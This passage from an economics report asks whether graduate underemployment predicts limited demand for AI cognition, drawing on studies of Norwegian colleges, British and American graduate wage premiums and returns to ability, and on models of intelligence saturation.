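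Both processes take time, because somebody has to notice the new graduates, develop or install the technology and train people to use it. Until then, extra graduates simply lower graduate pay.

Firms may also reorganise their work without inventing anything. Blundell, Green and Jin (2021), in *The UK as a Technological Follower*, describe a choice between a centralised firm, where a few managers make the decisions, and a decentralised one, where staff at every level make them. The decentralised firm needs more educated workers.

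Suppose a firm can organise ten workers in one of two ways. In a centralised team, one graduate directs nine non-graduates and the team brings in $110 an hour. In a decentralised team, four graduates and six non-graduates bring in $140. If competition leaves no profit, one graduate wage and nine non-graduate wages must add up to $110, and four graduate wages and six non-graduate wages to $140. The only wages that fit both sums are $20 an hour for graduates and $10 for non-graduates.

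Neither sum includes the number of graduates, so graduates earn $20 whether a workforce of 100 has 10, 25 or 40 of them. With 10 graduates, all ten teams are centralised. With 25, five are centralised and five decentralised, and with 40, all ten are decentralised. Beyond 40, there are no centralised teams left to convert, so each additional graduate lowers graduate pay.

### Norway's new colleges

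Norway's expansion of regional colleges came close to being an experiment. Its parliament voted in 1968 to open colleges offering two- or three-year courses, and extended the scheme across the country during the 1970s. *The Supply of Skill and Endogenous Technical Change* (Carneiro, Liu and Salvanes, 2018) studies 15 municipalities, out of nearly 400, where a college opened. Eight years after opening, the average college had about one full-time student for every four college-educated workers its area had in 1970.

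The study compared each town where a college opened with a synthetic control. This was a weighted average of other municipalities in the same part of Norway, with weights chosen so that the average matched the town's path before the opening. Ten years after the opening, the college-educated share of workers under 35 was nearly four percentage points higher than in the controls. The relative pay of young college-educated workers matched the controls at first and later exceeded them. Older college-educated workers faced little new competition, and their relative pay rose above that of the controls soon after the opening.

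To separate supply from demand, Carneiro and colleagues assumed that firms did not change their technology in the first two years, so that only the extra supply affected relative pay in that period. On that basis σ was 1.07, which means that extra graduates alone would have cut graduates' relative pay almost in proportion to their numbers. From the third year, demand raised graduates' relative pay by an additional 1.5 per cent a year. The results were similar when they assumed a delay of three or four years.

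Evidence other than wages supports the same conclusion. Manufacturing firms near the new colleges spent more on research and development and hired more people to do it. Plant records of output, staff and equipment showed that skilled workers had become more productive. The colleges did almost no research, so they could affect local technology only by supplying graduates. Military test scores showed no sign that graduates' average ability had changed.

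Nine of the 15 colleges taught science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and the whole effect on relative pay came from their towns. The other six colleges also raised the number of graduates, but relative pay in their towns hardly changed. Carneiro and colleagues warn that a college's subjects may have reflected the industries already in the town.

Findings from a town may also not apply to a whole country. A town's firms can sell more of what graduates make to the rest of Norway without pushing down the price, but a country that expands its graduate industries has to find buyers for much more of their output.

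### Britain's expansion

Britain's growth in graduates is a national-scale test of the premise. Blundell and colleagues report that 11 per cent of the population had a degree in 1993 and that the share had tripled by 2016, so the ratio of graduates to non-graduates rose about fourfold. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1.5 and no shift in demand, graduates' relative pay would have fallen by 60 per cent. Yet the gap between the median hourly wages of graduates and school-leavers hardly changed in more than twenty years.

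Blundell and colleagues found that the graduate wage gap stayed flat for men and women separately, for British nationals alone, and with or without people who had postgraduate degrees. This suggests that changes in who went to university did not hide a fall. In the private sector, however, the gap narrowed by about 3 per cent.

They also allowed for the falling ability of university entrants. In the extreme case, every extra graduate came from the top of the school-leavers' pay scale and joined the bottom of the graduates' scale. Even then, graduates' relative pay at constant ability fell by no more than about 5 per cent between people born in 1965–69, 16 per cent of whom graduated, and those born in 1975–79, 34 per cent of whom did. For people born in 1985–89, the possible fall was about 15 per cent.

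Demand for graduates rose roughly in line with supply. It seems unlikely that technology from elsewhere happened to favour graduates by exactly the right amount for two decades. When Blundell and colleagues fitted the standard equation to British data, the results implied that graduates and school-leavers were nearly perfect substitutes and that technology had not favoured graduates at all. They considered these results unreasonable.

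"The UK as a Technological Follower" (Blundell, Green and Jin, 2022) argues that British firms adopted ways of working already developed by American firms once there were enough graduates to staff them. The model is designed to produce a flat graduate wage premium, so the flat premium is not evidence for it. Changes inside workplaces are a better test. In a national survey that linked workers to their employers, staff had more control over how they did their jobs in the areas where the graduate share had grown most.

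Blundell and colleagues tested whether the link arose because graduates had moved to places with modern firms. They used only the growth in graduates that they could predict from parents' education and from the number of local people in the age groups the expansion affected most, and the link remained. Control over work also increased more among less educated staff than among graduates. The model predicts this because many graduates were already managers with authority under the old system.

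Britain's graduate wage premium stayed flat while measured overeducation rose around 1990. Both could be true if firms gave more responsibility to jobs that kept their old titles, because counts of overeducated workers based on occupation miss such changes.

The fourth premise is wrong about Britain, at least until 2010. After that, when most of the growth in graduate numbers was over, Blundell and colleagues find a small, statistically insignificant fall in the graduate wage premium.

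### The reversal after 2000

American evidence since 2000 gives much less support to the idea that demand follows supply. *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks* (Beaudry, Green and Sand, 2016) dates the turning point to the end of the technology boom. Abel and Deitz had used the same economists' account of that boom to explain underemployment. The share of Americans aged 25 to 54 in managerial, professional and technical jobs rose strongly between 1980 and 2000 and then levelled off. The workforce continued to become more educated, so the number of people suited to such jobs kept growing.

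Their explanation is that firms need more cognitive labour to build a new system than to run it. Suppose a bank with five analysts moves its business onto computers. It needs 30 analysts for the three years the work takes and ten to maintain the system afterwards. Demand falls by two-thirds when the project ends but stays twice as high as before it began. If most firms adopt the same technology in the same decade, demand rises and falls this way across the whole economy.

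Investment figures are consistent with this account. American spending on information technology grew as a share of national income from 1960 to 2000 and then declined, while software spending stayed flat. Management services, which includes many consultants and computer specialists, grew quickly in the 1990s and shrank in the 2000s. Beaudry and colleagues calculate that if this industry alone had kept growing at its earlier pace, the share of young graduates in cognitive jobs would not have declined.

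Graduates who moved down into clerical and service jobs after the boom pushed less educated workers into worse jobs or out of work. When both groups move down, the wage gap between them can stay the same while demand for skill falls, so a steady graduate wage premium doesn't prove that employers are absorbing graduates.

The data end in 2013, soon after a severe recession. Beaudry and colleagues accept that the employment figures would also fit an unusually strong boom between two large recessions. Underemployment among recent graduates has fallen from its 2014 peak, which suggests that some of the weakness was temporary.

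Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2025), in *New Technologies and the College Premium*, argue that graduates learn to use new technologies faster than other people, and that this advantage disappears as a technology becomes standard and everyone learns it. Evidence from patents and job advertisements supports this. Employers ask for graduates more often when they mention a young technology than when they mention an old one.

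In their model, the premium rises when invention accelerates, not simply because the rate of invention is high. Suppose ten technologies arrive each year, each stays in use for 40 years, and each needs graduates for its first ten. At any time, 100 of the 400 technologies in use, or a quarter, need graduates. If arrivals double to 20 a year, the share rises to 40 per cent after ten years (200 of 500), then returns to a quarter after 40 years (200 of 800).

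Hassan and colleagues find that the creation of new technologies sped up in the 1970s and slowed in the 2000s. They estimate that demand for graduates has nearly tripled since 1980, and they attribute about a quarter of that increase to the faster pace. They attribute the rest to other changes in production, which they take as given in their model. If the pace does not change again, they expect the graduate wage premium to be only halfway back to its long-run level by 2080.

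Bengali and colleagues date the turn in demand a little later, estimating that growth in relative demand slowed from the mid-1980s and became negative around 2010. Online job advertisements for graduates have also declined since 2010 relative to those for people with a high-school education. The rise in σ from 2.5 to 6 is part of the same change. A larger σ means that extra graduates lower graduate pay by less, but also that employers can more easily replace graduates with other workers.

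### Test scores and social skills

The argument from graduates is about ability, and the pay of people with high test scores is a closer measure of demand for it than the wage premium for a degree. Castex and Dechter (2014), in *The Changing Roles of Education and Ability in Wage Determination*, compared two groups of young Americans who had taken versions of the same aptitude test, one first interviewed in 1979 and the other in 1997. Cognitive skills had a 30 to 50 per cent larger effect on wages in the 1980s than in the 2000s, while the return to education was higher in the 2000s.

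Castex and Dechter attribute the fall in the wage return to measured ability to a change in the growth rate of technology. Their explanation fits the idea that employers pay most for ability while they are adapting to new technology. It also suggests that pay for the kind of intelligence that tests measure can fall while the college premium rises.

Hellerstein, Luo and Urzúa (2024), in *Toward an Understanding of the Returns to Cognitive Skills Across Cohorts*, dispute the fall in returns to cognitive skills, although they first reproduced it. For white men, an extra point on the test went with 0.68 per cent more pay in the older group and 0.46 per cent more in the younger. For white women the figures were 0.83 and 0.79, a difference that could be due to chance.

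Hellerstein and colleagues then noticed that the younger group had more people with very low scores. An ordinary regression draws one straight line through everybody, so its slope depends on how the scores are distributed. If pay rises slowly with the score at the bottom and quickly at the top, adding people at the bottom flattens the line, even if employers pay the same as before for every score. When the researchers gave both groups the older group's distribution of scores, the decline for white men vanished, while the decline for white women grew but was still modest.

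The change in scores could be an error, because the older group took the test on paper and the younger group on a computer. Hellerstein and colleagues found similar changes in two other national surveys of students, so the change is probably real. Their correction removes the main evidence that test ability lost value among men, but provides no evidence that ability gained value over two decades when computers spread through almost every workplace.

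Social skills did gain value. David Deming, in a 2017 paper that used the same two groups, found that the return to them was much greater in the 2000s than in the mid-1980s and 1990s. Between 1980 and 2012, the share of American workers in jobs that require a lot of mathematics but little social interaction, including many STEM jobs, fell by 3.3 percentage points. Nearly all job growth since 1980 has been in occupations that rely relatively heavily on social skills, according to the NBER's *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market*.

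Deming explains this with a model in which colleagues trade tasks. Suppose two consultants, Ana and Ben, each have to produce an analysis and a report. Ana needs one hour for an analysis and three for a report, and Ben needs three and one. Working alone, each spends four hours. If Ana does both analyses and Ben does both reports, each spends two. The trade is worthwhile only if explaining their work to each other takes each of them less than two hours. People who work well with others need less time for this, so they get more out of everyone's analytical skill, including their own.

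Employers may be able to use much more analysis and still be short of people who can fit it into a team's work. That could help explain why Chevalier and Lindley found that the worst-placed British graduates lacked management skills, not academic ones. Jobs that combined high mathematical and social skills did particularly well in Deming's figures, so those figures do not show that analytical ability is useless on its own.

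### Schooling without growth

Expanding schools and universities may not make a country's economy grow faster. In *Where Has All the Education Gone?*, Pritchett (2001) found no association across countries between increases in workers' schooling and growth in output per worker. Pritchett (2024) again noted that many countries had expanded schooling massively without sustained growth. Schooling also grew by similar amounts almost everywhere, so it could hardly explain the large differences between countries' growth rates.

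Only one of his three explanations supports the fourth premise. In some countries, he suggested, the supply of educated workers grew while demand for them stagnated, so the return to schooling fell quickly. In others, the schools may have been so bad that extra years taught nothing, leaving no additional ability to employ. Elsewhere, bad government may have drawn educated people into work that was profitable for them but did not add to output. He thinks the mix differs from country to country.

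At a single date, better-educated countries are much richer than others, by more than the effect of schooling on individual pay would predict. Within countries over five or ten years, however, the relationship between changes in schooling and changes in income disappears or turns negative. Errors in schooling records could explain part of this, since they distort small changes more than large differences between countries. Slow adjustment would also produce this pattern, because a poor country that doubles its number of graduates in ten years may need much longer to build the firms that could use them.

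### The premium in 2025 and 2026

The American college wage premium has mostly stayed between 67 and 80 per cent since 2000, according to Bengali and colleagues, but newer figures suggest that it is now falling. In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026), José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín put the wage gap at 0.626 in 2022 and 0.575 in 2026. If these are logarithms, as is usual, graduates' advantage shrank from about 87 to 78 per cent. The standard equation then implies the first sustained fall in relative demand for graduates in a series that begins in 1914. Azar and colleagues link roughly 28 per cent of the decline to occupations exposed to generative AI, but do not claim to have shown that the link is causal.

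Bengali and colleagues, whose data end in 2023, instead found a slight rise since the pandemic. They used weekly earnings from an annual survey, while Azar and colleagues used a monthly survey. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) points out that a change in the monthly survey can inflate the measured premium. To conceal very high wages, the Census Bureau used to record them at a fixed cap, but in April 2023 it began recording the average pay of the people above the cap. This immediately raised recorded pay at the top, so an analysis that ignored the change would be more likely to understate a fall in the premium than to show a false one.

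*Practice Makes Perfect* also notes that the premium had stopped rising well before 2022, so AI cannot explain why the long climb ended. The premium may also respond slowly to changes in demand. One study the paper describes found that American graduates earn 27 per cent more than non-graduates at age 25 and 60 per cent more at 55, largely because they move into professional jobs where pay rises faster with experience. If employers create fewer of these jobs for young people, much of the loss will appear only when those people are middle-aged.

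Times Higher Education's *Degree wage premium in decline since 2010, finds study* (2026) reports that in Australia, too, the advantage in pay and employment from post-school education has narrowed since peaking around 2010. The researchers expect it to narrow further as the government encourages more people to study. Rising supply may account for more of the decline there than in the United States, where Bengali and colleagues attribute it to demand.

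### How fast demand adjusts

The British expansion gives the best measure of how quickly an economy can absorb skilled people without cutting their pay. The ratio of graduates to non-graduates rose fourfold between 1993 and 2015, or about 6 per cent a year, which doubles the ratio every eleven years. The American estimates imply that demand kept up with growth of about 5 per cent a year before 1996 and about 3 per cent afterwards. At the British rate, a thousandfold increase in relative supply would take about 110 years.

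These rates are not maximums, since the British graduate premium never fell during the main expansion and employers might have absorbed graduates faster. But the United States in the 1970s shows that the maximum can be close to rates that governments reach, and that graduates' pay falls for about a decade when supply grows faster than that.

Firms adjusted fastest where they could copy others. Norwegian firms near a STEM college began to respond within a few years, and British firms could adopt a form of organisation that already worked in the United States. American firms had to discover how to run a company with computers and many graduates, and their investment in information technology rose for 40 years before levelling off. According to Hassan and colleagues, the technologies that appear most often in job advertisements are even now 34 years old in the densest American labour markets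 and 52 years old in the less dense half.

Copying also depends on having people with the right skills. In Norway, extra graduates raised demand for skilled work when they had studied technical subjects, and in the United States, workers with analytical skill gained most when they also had social skill. Managers also had to hand over decisions, which recruitment alone does not bring about.

The fourth premise is therefore false over decades. Rich countries found work for several times as many graduates as they once had, often without a fall in graduates' relative pay. The premise is often true over a few years, and it can become true again when a wave of new technology matures, as seems to have happened in the United States after 2000. A sudden, very large increase in the supply of cognitive labour would put employers in the position of American firms in the 1970s rather than British firms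 in the 1990s, because no other country has already worked out how to organise companies around it.

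## How buying machine cognition differs from hiring a graduate

The fifth premise of the argument from graduates is that machine cognition resembles graduate labour. The comparison is reasonable because both produce memos, forecasts and code. But a firm hires a graduate for months at a wage she can live on, whereas it buys machine cognition by the token. The differences between the two make graduate underemployment a worse guide to the demand for AI in some ways and a better one in others.

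### The price of an hour's analysis

A café throws away unsold pastries every evening. An hour's analysis of last week's till records would show how many to order and save about $5. A graduate analyst charges $30 an hour, so the owner keeps guessing. If an AI system does the same analysis for five cents, the owner buys it every week.

Underemployment figures reflect employers' hiring decisions at graduate wages. They suggest that many additional hours of analysis are worth less than $30 each to employers, but they don't show whether those hours are worth $5 or nothing. Because machine cognition costs less, graduate underemployment is weaker evidence about demand for it, at least about how much of it people will use.

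We can infer less from this about how much firms will spend. Suppose the firms in a town could use 100 analyses a week. Ten are worth more than $30 each, another 30 between $5 and $30, and the other 60 between five cents and $5.

| Price of an analysis | Analyses bought | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | 10 | $300 |
| $5 | 40 | $200 |
| 5 cents | 100 | $5 |

Use rises tenfold, but spending falls by 98 per cent. To spend $300 again, the town would need 6,000 uses for a five-cent analysis. It might find them, but we can't tell from the record of graduate employment, because nobody could ever hire a graduate at that price.

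Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of its AI system, Claude. They estimated that 27 per cent of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it, including interactive dashboards and experiments that would have cost too much by hand. They used Claude in 59 per cent of their work, so roughly a sixth of everything they did was work they would not otherwise have done. This suggests real demand for work that is not worth paying an engineer to do. But Anthropic sells Claude, the figures are the staff's own estimates, and they considered some of the extra projects merely nice to have.

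Price does not fully explain why graduates' skills go unused, though. A café that employs a barista with a chemistry degree already pays her wage, so having her analyse the till records in a quiet hour would cost the owner almost nothing. Employers could often use the spare skills of overskilled staff at little extra cost but, by the workers' own account, do not. This strengthens the argument from graduates, because it suggests that some ability goes unused even at a price near zero. The evidence is not conclusive, since baristas get few quiet hours and the owner may not know that one of them can do statistics.

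### Wage floors and the option of pouring coffee

Graduates will not work for five cents an hour, and in most rich countries it would be illegal to pay them so little. The chemist in the earlier wage-bargaining example would accept nothing below $18. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites research by the economist John Horton, who found that after minimum wages took effect in online labour markets, fewer firms hired, people worked fewer hours and clients posted fewer low-paid jobs. Some buyers evidently want work only at prices below what people will accept or can legally be paid, and a count of underemployed graduates does not include their demand.

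AI has no reservation wage, but it still has a price floor because sellers have to cover the cost of running it. Customers also compete for computing, so if a drug company will pay a dollar for chip time that is worth ten cents to a café, the café goes without. The lack of a reservation wage therefore weakens the inference from graduate underemployment to demand for AI only while computing is plentiful.

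The chemist can hold out for $18 partly because she can work in a café instead. When analysis pays less than café work, she stops offering analysis, which keeps its price from falling further. A surplus AI system can't switch to café work, at least until robots are cheap and capable, so it stays in the market for cognitive labour. Its seller cuts the price until somebody finds a use for it or the price no longer covers the electricity to run it.

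Machine cognition is more likely than graduate labour to be fully used, because an AI system will do work that would not draw a graduate away from a job as a barista. Its value is less likely to last, however. Physical work cannot absorb a surplus of machine cognition as it can a surplus of graduates, so too much machine cognition could push its price much lower than a surplus of graduates ever pushed graduate pay.

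### Buying by the task

Suppose a small importer needs someone to read contracts for three hours a week, and each hour is worth $100 to the firm. A full-time graduate at $30 an hour costs $1,200 a week, so the importer does not hire one, even though it values those three hours at more than three times the graduate's wage. Forty such firms have 120 hours of work a week between them, enough for three full-time graduates, but none of them advertises a job. Each firm can use an AI system for only the three hours it needs.

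People already sell their work in small pieces. Lawyers bill by the hour, and clients can buy a single project on platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr. But those clients cannot see a freelancer's quality in advance, so they rely on ratings. Ratings tend to bunch near the top of the scale, which makes them less useful for telling good workers from adequate ones.

AI may reduce this problem for people as well. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents acting for buyers and sellers will lower the costs of searching, communicating and making contracts, but will also create congestion and make prices harder to compare. If those costs fall, some underemployed graduates could find work that is now too small to advertise.

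Hiring also has a fixed cost. If recruiting and training a graduate costs $3,000, that adds about 75 cents an hour over two years of full-time work, but $30 an hour over a 100-hour project, enough to double a $30 wage. A firm can start using an AI system in minutes and stop without a redundancy payment. Search frictions cause part of graduate underemployment, and buyers of AI avoid most of them, so graduate underemployment is weak evidence that AI will go unused.

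Buyers of AI still have to find out which systems are any good. New AI agents have no work history, and benchmark scores can be a poor guide to real work. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* suggests that good workers may be harder to identify on the marketplaces for AI agents that opened in early 2026 than on human platforms, because adding a new agent is cheap and checks are limited. However, until the developer changes the model, a buyer who tests one copy of an AI system learns much more about every other copy than an employer who tests one graduate learns about the next.

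### Copies and speed

*AI and the Economy* (2026) describes AI as synthetic labour that works without fatigue, copies almost instantly and operates in many places at once. *Evolving the Productivity Equation* (2025) calls digital labour non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others, because one trained model can serve a million users as easily as one. This holds for the model's skills, which a developer pays to create once, whereas universities have to teach every graduate separately. But answering queries uses chips that have to be built, and a thousand queries need roughly a thousand times the chip time of one.

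By copying a model, a firm can do some kinds of work that it could hardly organise with graduates. One researcher at Anthropic, for example, ran many versions of Claude at once, each trying a different approach to a problem. Suppose a single attempt succeeds one time in ten. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88 per cent with 20 copies and 98.5 per cent with 40, so the first 20 copies add far more than the next 20. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gains probably level off sooner.

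Copying machine cognition weakens the comparison with graduates because it adds uses that graduates could not serve. But the speed of copying strengthens the comparison because it makes a surplus more likely. A developer with enough chips could expand the supply of machine cognition much faster than Britain expanded its supply of graduates.

### Knowledge of the firm

Engineers at Anthropic often found it quicker to do a job themselves than to explain it to Claude. One of them, who had a lot of knowledge about the team's code that Claude lacked, called this the "cold start problem" and thought it was probably the biggest obstacle to using Claude more. A newly hired graduate also lacks this knowledge, but after some months she has picked up most of what she needs. She takes it with her when she resigns, while good notes written for an AI system would be available to every copy of it.

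Some of the knowledge a firm relies on is not written down. The economist Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion, gives the example of Zeiss, a German company that makes mirrors for chipmaking machines. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. Nobody at Zeiss could fully explain how the company makes them, because the knowledge consists of many small tricks that different employees use, sometimes without realising it. Smith forecasts that AI will collect such knowledge from cameras and sensors and quickly suggest improvements. For now, AI systems lack local knowledge, much as recent graduates do, which supports the fifth premise.

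### Responsibility for errors

Suppose the café owner spends ten minutes checking the AI's pastry order before placing it. If the owner's time is worth $30 an hour, the check costs $5 and brings the total cost of the analysis to $5.05, which is more than the $5 it saves. The owner would do better to keep guessing, and a further cut in the price of AI would hardly matter because the AI accounts for only five cents of the total. A cheaper check is to look in the bin at closing time to see how much was wasted. Contracts are harder to check because a mistake may come to light only years later in court.

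In Anthropic's August 2025 survey, more than half of the staff said they could fully delegate at most 20 per cent of their work to Claude, although some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean no checking at all. Staff handed over tasks that were easy to check and tended to keep design decisions for themselves. Better models have probably raised the share since.

Junior graduates' work also needs checking, but a manager can gradually stop checking a graduate who has proved reliable, partly because she will answer for her mistakes and has a career to protect. When an AI system makes a mistake, a person or company has to answer for it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the human capacity to verify AI's work as scarce. If that capacity declines, firms will rely more on AI to monitor AI, which adds its own risks. Replacing junior staff makes the shortage worse, because people learn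 to judge the work in junior jobs.

When a person has to check a machine's output, part of the cost of machine cognition is a human wage. An employer who would not pay that wage for analysis may not pay it for checking either, so the need for checking strengthens the inference from graduate underemployment to weak demand for machine cognition. The effect is small where checking is quick.

### More thinking or better thinking

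The discussion so far has treated AI as a cheap and tireless graduate. Amodei's country of geniuses would add better intelligence as well as more of it. Graduate underemployment is evidence about the value of more intelligence of ordinary quality, but it is weak evidence about demand for rare ability, just as a surplus of decent club footballers is weak evidence of what a team would pay for a great one.

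Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Genius on Demand*, make the distinction precise. In their model, there is one known answer, and each question lies at some distance d from it. Ordinary workers extend what is already known, and their answers become less reliable with distance. Geniuses work out the exact answer, at a cost that rises with distance. The values of their answers are

ordinary worker: 1 − d/q, or zero if d is greater than q

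genius: 1 − η × d²

q measures how much uncertainty a decision-maker can tolerate, and η measures how quickly a genius's costs rise. Suppose q is 0.25, η is 2, and questions are spread evenly over distances from 0 to 0.5.

| Distance from the known answer | Ordinary worker | Genius | Gain from using a genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
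| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Without geniuses, half of the questions go unanswered, no matter how many ordinary workers there are. There can therefore be a surplus of ordinary workers and a severe shortage of geniuses at the same time. Geniuses are most valuable at the point where ordinary workers can no longer answer the questions.

If an unlimited number of AI geniuses as good as human ones become available, they answer every question, and the total value of the answers rises from 0.25 to about 0.83. In this example, they would replace all the ordinary workers even if their costs rose up to eight times as fast with distance as a human genius's.

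The next AI genius then adds nothing, because Agrawal and colleagues fix the set of questions in advance. In practice, answers often raise new questions, so this limit comes partly from that assumption. Still, it is striking that a model built around the value of genius does not support the idea that demand for it is unlimited.

### What exceptional people earn and produce

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the pay of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Average scores rose with pay across most of the range but levelled off above €60,000 a year, at one standard deviation above the mean, which about a sixth of people exceed. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

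The sociologists attribute this to family background and luck. They drew on simulations by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu, which Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains. If early success makes later success more likely, the most successful people are often moderately able ones who had a lucky start, because moderately able people far outnumber brilliant ones.

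Employers may still pay for exceptional ability despite this finding. Suppose a country has 100 brilliant people and 1,000 merely clever ones, and that 20 of the brilliant and 50 of the clever reach the top jobs. Most top earners are merely clever, yet a brilliant person is four times as likely to become one. The Swedish test also has only nine grades, and about one person in 25 gets the top one, so it cannot separate the gifted from the extraordinary. The University of Amsterdam (2023) noted in its summary that the study covers only men, only Sweden and only cognitive skills. Even so, the finding undermines the assumption that very high salaries prove that very high intelligence is scarce.

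Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the exercise with Finnish conscripts and found that average ability rose faster near the top of the pay scale, with no plateau. He also sorted the men by test score instead of pay, which comes closer to measuring what employers pay for ability. Average pay rose with score throughout, slightly faster at the top. Terviö could not explain why the two countries differ. Top earners in one of them may have taken more of their income as capital gains, or tried less hard on the test. His draft is preliminary, but his data understate the highest wages, which would tend to hide a steep rise.

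Other evidence favours continuing returns to ability. *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* used data on 48,558 people in the United States and Britain and found no level beyond which higher ability stopped helping. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule followed contestants in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. Each extra point out of 42 was associated with 2.6 per cent more lifetime mathematics publications and 4.5 per cent more citations. In *Finding Young Einsteins*, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024) report that about one gold medallist in 50 wins a major science prize, 40 times the rate among undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The prizes are weaker evidence than the publications, because the number of prizes would not rise if every scientist became cleverer.

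Even this ability can go to waste. Contestants from low-income countries produced 35 per cent fewer mathematics publications than equally talented ones from rich countries, largely because fewer of them took a mathematics doctorate. Agarwal and Gaule suggest that the causes include weak research training at home and better-paid careers elsewhere. This is the nearest equivalent of graduate underemployment among the exceptionally able, and it seems to have little to do with a shortage of unsolved problems in mathematics.

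All these studies measure the return to higher ability when exceptional people are rare, so they don't show how much one more such person would add if there were already a million.

### Whether intelligence has a ceiling

Studies of people cannot show how much more intelligent than people a machine could be. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Efficiency has a maximum, as an engine cannot turn more than all of its fuel's energy into motion. In March 2026, Chollet argued that people are already fairly close to the limit, calling intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". If people learned 90 per cent as efficiently as possible, the best possible mind would learn only a ninth more efficiently than they do. He accepts that machines are faster and have better memories, but thinks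 people can get most of those advantages from tools.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar view for a different reason. They think many real-world outcomes, such as elections, contain so much randomness that trained people already forecast them about as well as anyone could.

Towell replies in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* that any such limit applies only to some kinds of problems. People can consider roughly seven things at once, which suits problems that break into small parts. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner still has to think about them a few at a time. Towell's example is protein folding, where thousands of parts of a molecule affect one another. Biologists with supercomputers struggled with it for decades before the AI system AlphaFold predicted the structures. Chollet could answer that people built AlphaFold, so it counts as one of their tools.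 That may save his definition, but it matters little to demand, because a drug company pays for the structure either way.

Smith, on Noahpinion, accepts that individual intelligence may have a ceiling. He thinks AI could still raise productivity greatly, because firms can make more of it and because it can use patterns too complicated for people to grasp or explain to one another.

AI's mathematical results in 2026 are evidence against the idea that people are near the limit in every field. An AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about which polynomial functions have polynomial inverses. The mathematician Terence Tao used AI to help understand the solution. AI also solved an important problem in quantum cryptography, and the best models can now easily solve many of the open problems left by Paul Erdős. Chollet could argue that these results came from speed and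 stamina rather than a better conversion ratio. Either way, much more was possible than mathematicians had achieved in 87 years.

Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI, because it needs no new data and others can check the answers. Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes, puts coding and most administrative work in the same category, but argues that most of what matters involves complex systems, where a smarter reasoner still lacks facts. The disproof of the Jacobian conjecture is evidence that AI can supply rare ability, but few firms needed the result, so it is not evidence that anyone will pay much for that ability.

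### What survives of the argument from graduates

The fifth premise is too weak to support the original conclusion. Machine cognition resembles graduate labour mainly because both need knowledge of the firm and somebody to check the work. It differs in price, minimum purchase and hiring cost, and any of these differences could mean that firms have unseen demand that no graduate was able to meet. Idle graduates therefore do not show that firms will use only a little machine cognition, or that their spending on it will stop rising.

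The argument that machine intelligence will lack lasting value still holds for intelligence of ordinary quality. Employers already leave some of their existing staff's ability unused, and cheap machines add to the supply without removing the need for local knowledge and checking. We should therefore expect the millionth hour of routine machine analysis to be worth far less than a graduate's hourly wage. Underemployment is hardly evidence about the value of intelligence well beyond that of most graduates, and studies of exceptional people mostly point to high returns while such ability is scarce.

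## How the structure of tasks limits the value of more intelligence

Suppose the café owner keeps buying better analysis of the till records until the weekly pastry order is exactly right. The café now throws nothing away, so better analysis can't save any more money. If the oven is already full, the owner needs a bigger oven to sell more. Baking has become a bottleneck task, meaning that it limits total output however well the café does everything else.

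The limit set by the structure of tasks does not depend on wages, hiring costs or the quality of the thinking, so it would apply to a country of geniuses as much as to a history graduate. This is Cowen's point about scarce factors of production. In formal models, the strength of the limit depends heavily on how easily intelligence can replace other inputs.

### Two sectors and one elasticity

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, the AI researcher Kording and the economist Marinescu (2025) divide the economy into two sectors. The intelligence sector does all the work that people could do remotely, which is roughly what this report means by cognitive labour. The physical sector does everything else, including skilled in-person work such as surgery and classroom teaching. Intelligence makes physical work less wasteful but cannot replace all of it. For example, AI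 might write better lesson plans, but a teacher still has to hold the attention of thirty children.

If the two sectors have equal weight, total output takes the same form as in Katz and Murphy's model of college and high-school labour:

Y = (0.5 × P^r + 0.5 × I^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

Here P is the output of the physical sector, I is the output of the intelligence sector and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. If buyers pay for intelligence what one more unit of it adds to output, its price is

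0.5 × (Y/I)^(1 − r)

and spending on intelligence is that price times I. The table keeps P at 1 and increases I, first with an elasticity of 0.5 (r = −1) and then with an elasticity of 2 (r = 0.5).

| Intelligence (I) | Output if σ = 0.5 | Spending on intelligence if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 2 | Spending on intelligence if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.17 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
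| 100 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 30 | 27.5 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 0 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

With the lower elasticity, ten times as much intelligence raises output by 82 per cent, a hundred times as much raises it by 98 per cent, and no amount more than doubles it. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. The tenfold increase also lowers the price of a unit of intelligence by 97 per cent, so buyers spend about a third as much on intelligence as before.

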